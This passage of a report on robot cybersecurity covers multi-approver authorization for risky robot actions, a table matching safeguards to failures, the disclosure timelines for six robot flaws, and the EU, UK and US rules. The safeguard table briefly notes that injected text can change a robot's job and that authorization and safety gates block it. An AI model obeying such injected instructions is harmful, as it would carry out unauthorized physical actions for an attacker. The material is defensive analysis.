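AuthGuard-R lets a mission require more signatures for riskier actions, so that one stolen key does not let a thief order a dangerous one. One operator might be enough for driving along a public corridor, an operator and a supervisor for entering a restricted room, and a larger group for turning off a safety device. Each approval expires and covers only one exact action, so permission to enter one room cannot be used to enter another. The paper's evidence is a proof and a single hand-written test, in which the system refused an action without enough approvals.

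Choosing how many approvers to require involves a trade-off between security and availability. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of deceiving any one approver, and each approver is available 80% of the time.

| Rule | Chance that the attacker gets approval | Chance that a real request gets approval at once |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 80% |
| Both of two people | 0.25% | 64% |
| Any two of five people | 2.3% | 99% |

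Requiring approval from any two of five people makes deception harder than relying on one person and leaves the robot waiting less often. Requiring approval from both of two people makes deception much harder, but it would leave the robot waiting more than a third of the time.

The arithmetic holds only if deceiving one approver doesn't make it easier to deceive the next. That condition failed in the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Large transfers needed approval from several people, but the thieves had tampered with the website on which all of them reviewed the transaction, so each saw an ordinary transfer and signed something else. A hospital whose supervisors all check missions in the same app has the same weakness. A second approver adds the most protection when they see the request on a different device, through different software,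 and have time to read it.

### Matching safeguards to failures

| Safeguard | Failure it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate key in each robot's secure chip | One extracted key opens the whole fleet | Use of the chip by an intruder on the robot |
| Ownership check on every request | A valid customer commands someone else's robot | Staff accounts and false ownership records |
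| Short-lived credentials | An old or copied token works for months | Theft of the secret that renews the token |
| Signed updates with a version counter | Forged or outdated firmware | Code altered before signing, or a stolen signing key |
| Secured ROS 2 | A hijacked program sends commands outside its role | Copied keys and root access |
| Isolation with a verified kernel | An intruder spreads from the camera to flight control | Spying through the camera, and bad orders over permitted channels |
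| Authorization gate (AuthGuard-R) | Injected text changes the robot's job | A wrongly written mission |
| Safety gate (RoboGuard, PROTEA) | A harmful plan reaches the motors | Harmless-looking unauthorized jobs, errors in the map or the judge |
| Emergency stop in the power circuit | Software keeps a machine moving | Falls, if the robot has to balance |
| Force limit in the motor circuit | A hard blow from any bad command | Sharp tools and gentle misuse |
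| Working offline | Takeover through the manufacturer's servers | Attackers on Bluetooth or the home network |
| Approval by several people | One stolen key or deceived operator orders a dangerous action | A shared screen that deceives all of them |

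## Disclosure of flaws and legal duties of manufacturers

Robot makers could have built most of these safeguards into their machines before selling them. They usually added a missing safeguard only after an outsider found the flaw, and some took months to do so. Few laws required them to move faster, because the strictest European rules had not taken effect by December 2026.

### How long six repairs took

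In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the maker and publishes it once it is fixed or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed. The dates of these steps come from researchers' logs, company statements and press reports.

| Flaw | Reported to the maker | Answered | Published | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | 14 May 2025 | May 2025, then silence after July | 20 September 2025 | Unitree announced most fixes on 29 September, but AHA! found this one missing on 7 October |
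| Go2 database flaw | 3 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 |
| DJI Romo | Late January 2026 (DJI says it found the flaw itself) | 10 February 2026 | Mid-February 2026 | 8 February, complete by 11 February 2026 |
| Shark | 1 March 2026 | March 2026 | 13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| Yarbo | 12 April 2026 | Before 7 May 2026, defending the tunnel | 7 May 2026 | In stages from 8 May 2026 |
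| UniBLEed | May 2026 | By July 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Cloud by 6 August 2026; firmware on 1 September, unconfirmed |

The Shark case is the best evidence here that publication speeds up repairs. According to CyberInsider (2026), SharkNinja acknowledged tokay0's report in March but had repaired nothing when he published. By then he had waited 134 days, about six weeks longer than the usual 90. The repair came a week later and needed only a change to a server rule, so technical difficulty does not explain the wait. If SharkNinja had had a constant 1 in 134 chance of finishing the repair on any given day, the chance of finishing in the week after publication would have been 1 − (133/134)^7, or about 5%. SharkNinja's disclosure policy promises regular updates until a flaw is resolved (Vacuum Wars, *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026), but it sets no date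 for a repair.

Yarbo defended its tunnel in private and disabled it within a day of publication. The Go2 case is less clear. On 20 February, Laflamme told Unitree when he planned to publish, and the update arrived four days later. But Unitree had already mentioned a repair in December, so the deadline may only have sped up the release of a nearly finished fix. DJI issued its first fix before any press report but completed the repair overnight after The Verge's demonstration, when it knew an article was coming. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that other problems remained, including the camera PIN.

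These six cases are not enough to show how much publicity matters. Three of them concern one company, and a researcher went public in all six, so the table leaves out flaws that makers repaired quietly after a private report. Larger studies of ordinary software are consistent with the Shark case. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared many vendors' response times and found that, once a flaw was public, the chance of a repair at any given moment rose about two and a half times.

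Official bodies can also publicise flaws. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station* describes flaws that Dennis Giese, Braelynn Luedtke and Chris Anderson reported to Ecovacs, including base stations that accepted forged updates. The US agency published the advisory on 15 May 2025, and by 10 July Ecovacs had updates for every affected model. That is fairly quick for a firmware repair, but the company had reason to be careful because intruders had made its vacuums shout abuse at their owners a year earlier.

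### Unitree's change of approach

When Finisterre reported UniPwn in May 2025, Unitree had no address for security reports. According to the log in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025), he wrote to about a dozen addresses, including sales and human resources. Unitree created a security address two weeks later. The company turned down an in-person demonstration and a request to lend the researchers a robot, and in July it said fixes could take "quarters or years".

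The log does not record whether the researchers ever sent Unitree the full technical details. Much of it concerns the terms on which they would send them, so Unitree may have had less information than SharkNinja did. Because of the breakdown, Makris and Finisterre announced that they would publish any further Unitree flaws without warning the company first.

On 19 November 2025, two months after UniPwn became public, Unitree opened a security response centre. Laflamme found its staff overstretched but prompt and respectful. In 2026 the company fixed the cloud part of UniBLEed about two months after he reported it, and paid him at least $5,000.

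Laflamme believes Unitree was trying to win back trust after UniPwn. That is probably right, but there are other explanations. Unitree had advertised for security staff in June 2025, before UniPwn was published, and was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $7 billion, which gave it good reason to avoid further embarrassment.

A bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw, gives researchers a reason to contact the maker first. DJI paid $30,000 for one of the Romo findings, and DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* reports that more than 300 researchers have sent in reports since the company's programme began nearly a decade ago. In 2017, however, Finisterre turned down a $30,000 DJI bounty because he thought the company's terms threatened his freedom to discuss his findings.

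### Publishing before the repair

Owners cannot protect themselves from a flaw they do not know about. A Shark owner who read tokay0's article could disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi that evening. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had also tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police, who were testing a Go2, before UniPwn became public. He said they ignored him, which left publication as the only way to warn them.

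Keeping a flaw secret also protects owners only while nobody else knows about it. DJI says its own staff found the Romo flaw first and two independent researchers then reported it, all within a few weeks. Private reports can also leak. In November 2025 a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted a link on X to a confidential page that Laflamme and Peng had made for Unitree. The pair believe this was an honest mistake.

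The objection to early publication is strongest for firmware flaws. Makris and Finisterre released working attack software for UniPwn, including a phone app, when no fix existed. Anyone could use it against robots whose owners did not know about the flaw, and even owners who did had few options. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to isolate the robot's Wi-Fi and turn off Bluetooth, but added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

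Researchers can, at least partly, warn owners without helping attackers. tokay0 described the flaw but withheld his attack code, and SharkNinja still acted within a week. A detailed description does help a capable attacker, and AI tools that can write the missing code have made withholding it less useful. Even so, I would hold back working code for firmware flaws until some weeks after the update, because owners install updates slowly. Yarbo had to ask owners who had taken their robots offline to reconnect them briefly to receive the repair.

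A firm deadline for publishing a flaw seems better than publishing it immediately or waiting indefinitely. The manufacturer knows how long it has to fix the flaw, and the researcher does not have to judge each month whether the company is sincere.

### What the laws require

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard, where the risks justify it. Machines must also record changes to the software on which their safety depends. A stranger steering a Yarbo mower or a G1 clearly creates a hazard, but a stranger watching through a camera does not create one under the regulation. The regulation also excludes household appliances already covered by EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, such as robot vacuums. Because the requirement concerns attempts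 by third parties, it probably doesn't cover the manufacturer's own use of a tunnel.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) covers most products with software and a data connection. From 11 December 2027, its design duties require protection from unauthorised access, and protection of commands and programs against changes the user has not approved. These duties also cover the maker's cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so they would apply to DJI's broker. Manufacturers must repair flaws without delay, offer free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years, and publish a policy for coordinated disclosure. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

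One part of the act has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. "Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence of malicious use, so a researcher's test on their own robot does not trigger the duty. The duty would probably not have applied to any of the six cases, since none has publicly known malicious use, but it would have applied to the hijacked Ecovacs vacuums. In 2023 more than 50 security specialists objected to an earlier draft, warning that it would give governments a running list of unrepaired flaws that they could misuse or that could be stolen. The final version lets authorities delay sharing a report in some circumstances.

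British law has banned universal default passwords on consumer connected products since 29 April 2024. Each password must be unique to the product or chosen by the user. Makers must also state how to report a flaw and how long they will supply security updates, but the law sets no minimum support period and no deadline for fixing flaws. The password rule does not count cryptographic keys as passwords, so it would have covered Yarbo's root password but not Unitree's Bluetooth key, although both were shared across a fleet.

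The table assumes that each rule had been fully in force and that the maker sold the product where it applies.

| Flaw | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | UK password ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Go2 database flaw | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| DJI Romo | Not covered | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Shark | Not covered | Forbidden | Allowed |
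| Yarbo | Forbidden | Shared credentials forbidden, a well-secured tunnel perhaps allowed | Root password forbidden |
| UniBLEed | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars, vans, trucks and buses in the EU since July 2024, covers none of the six products. It requires vehicle makers to run an audited process for managing cyber risks, monitor for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Its list of threats includes staff abusing their privileges on the maker's servers. But it regulates how makers manage risk and does not prohibit remote access. A new electric bus can comply and still have an update channel that reaches the battery controls, like the one Ruter found on its Yutong bus.

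A legal duty also does not guarantee that anyone checks for the right flaws. EU security rules for internet-connected radio equipment took effect in August 2025, two months before the Romo went on sale. DroneDJ reports that the Romo has a certificate under these rules, despite the broker flaw. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of most ordinary products may assess their own compliance. DJI's engineers could have declared in good faith that the Romo met the access-control requirement, since it did check who was connecting.

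### Rules about where a robot comes from

The United States instead restricts robots by where they are made. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which prevents new models from getting the approval they need for sale. It had added foreign-made drones on 22 December 2025, and DJI sued over that decision in February 2026. A further proposal would stop imports of some foreign "military-grade" drones that the FCC has already approved, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

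The robot listing covers ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and have sensors, a data connection and navigation software. This includes vacuums, mowers and humanoids, but not fixed factory arms, road vehicles or medical devices. Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* says that a robot counts as domestic if its maker assembles it in the US and buys at least 65% of its components by value there, rising to 75% by 2029. Makers can ask the Department of War for an exemption.

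The official justification for the listing relies partly on the flaws in the table. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the supporting determination cites UniPwn, the Go1 tunnel and a case matching the Romo's. Some retellings overstate that last case. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) places up to 7,000 of the exposed robots in American homes, but DJI had launched the Romo in Europe, and the machines Azdoufal listed were in 24 countries.

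If the listing had existed earlier, it would have kept new models of nearly all six products off the American market, whether or not they had flaws. It does not affect models already sold there. It also complicates repairs, because FCC rules restrict later changes to listed equipment. The agency had to issue a waiver, which runs until at least 1 January 2029, so that makers could keep sending security updates to approved models.

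The best argument for considering a robot's country of origin is that no test covers the update its maker will send next year. The maker holds the signing key, a government may be able to compel the maker, and the proofs about hidden backdoors suggest that an inspector could miss a deliberate one. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 also require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. A researcher who privately warns Unitree or DJI may thus be informing the Chinese government long before any owner hears of the flaw. Requirements for passwords and ownership checks do not address this early disclosure.

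As written, however, the American rule depends more on where equipment is made than on which government is behind it. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) states that it identifies equipment "by place of production, not by entity". SharkNinja, an American company, would be barred from selling a new vacuum made abroad, while a Chinese company with an American factory and enough American parts could be allowed to sell one. The cost of motors and batteries is also a poor guide to who writes the firmware.

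Hollister, quoted in Reason's *FCC Bans Foreign-Made Robots, Including Roombas* (2026), objects that the government asks applicants for an exemption where they make their robots and whether they will move production, but nothing about security. Vacuum Wars reports that the exemption for Matic's floor-cleaning robot does require continued product vetting as well as a plan to move manufacturing, though it is unclear what the vetting covers. Two American robot makers welcomed the rule because it will eventually shield them from cheaper Chinese competitors. That may be a legitimate aim, but it is industrial policy, and an American-made robot with one password for the whole fleet would be as easy to take over as a foreign one with the same flaw.

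Technical rules would help owners of household robots more than restrictions on country of origin, since five of the six flaws resulted from a missing check that a competent audit of both robot and servers could find. Such restrictions make more sense for a police force or an airbase, where a foreign government has a reason to look through the camera. The FCC listing applies to household robot vacuums and, as The Hacker News notes, does not affect federal purchases.
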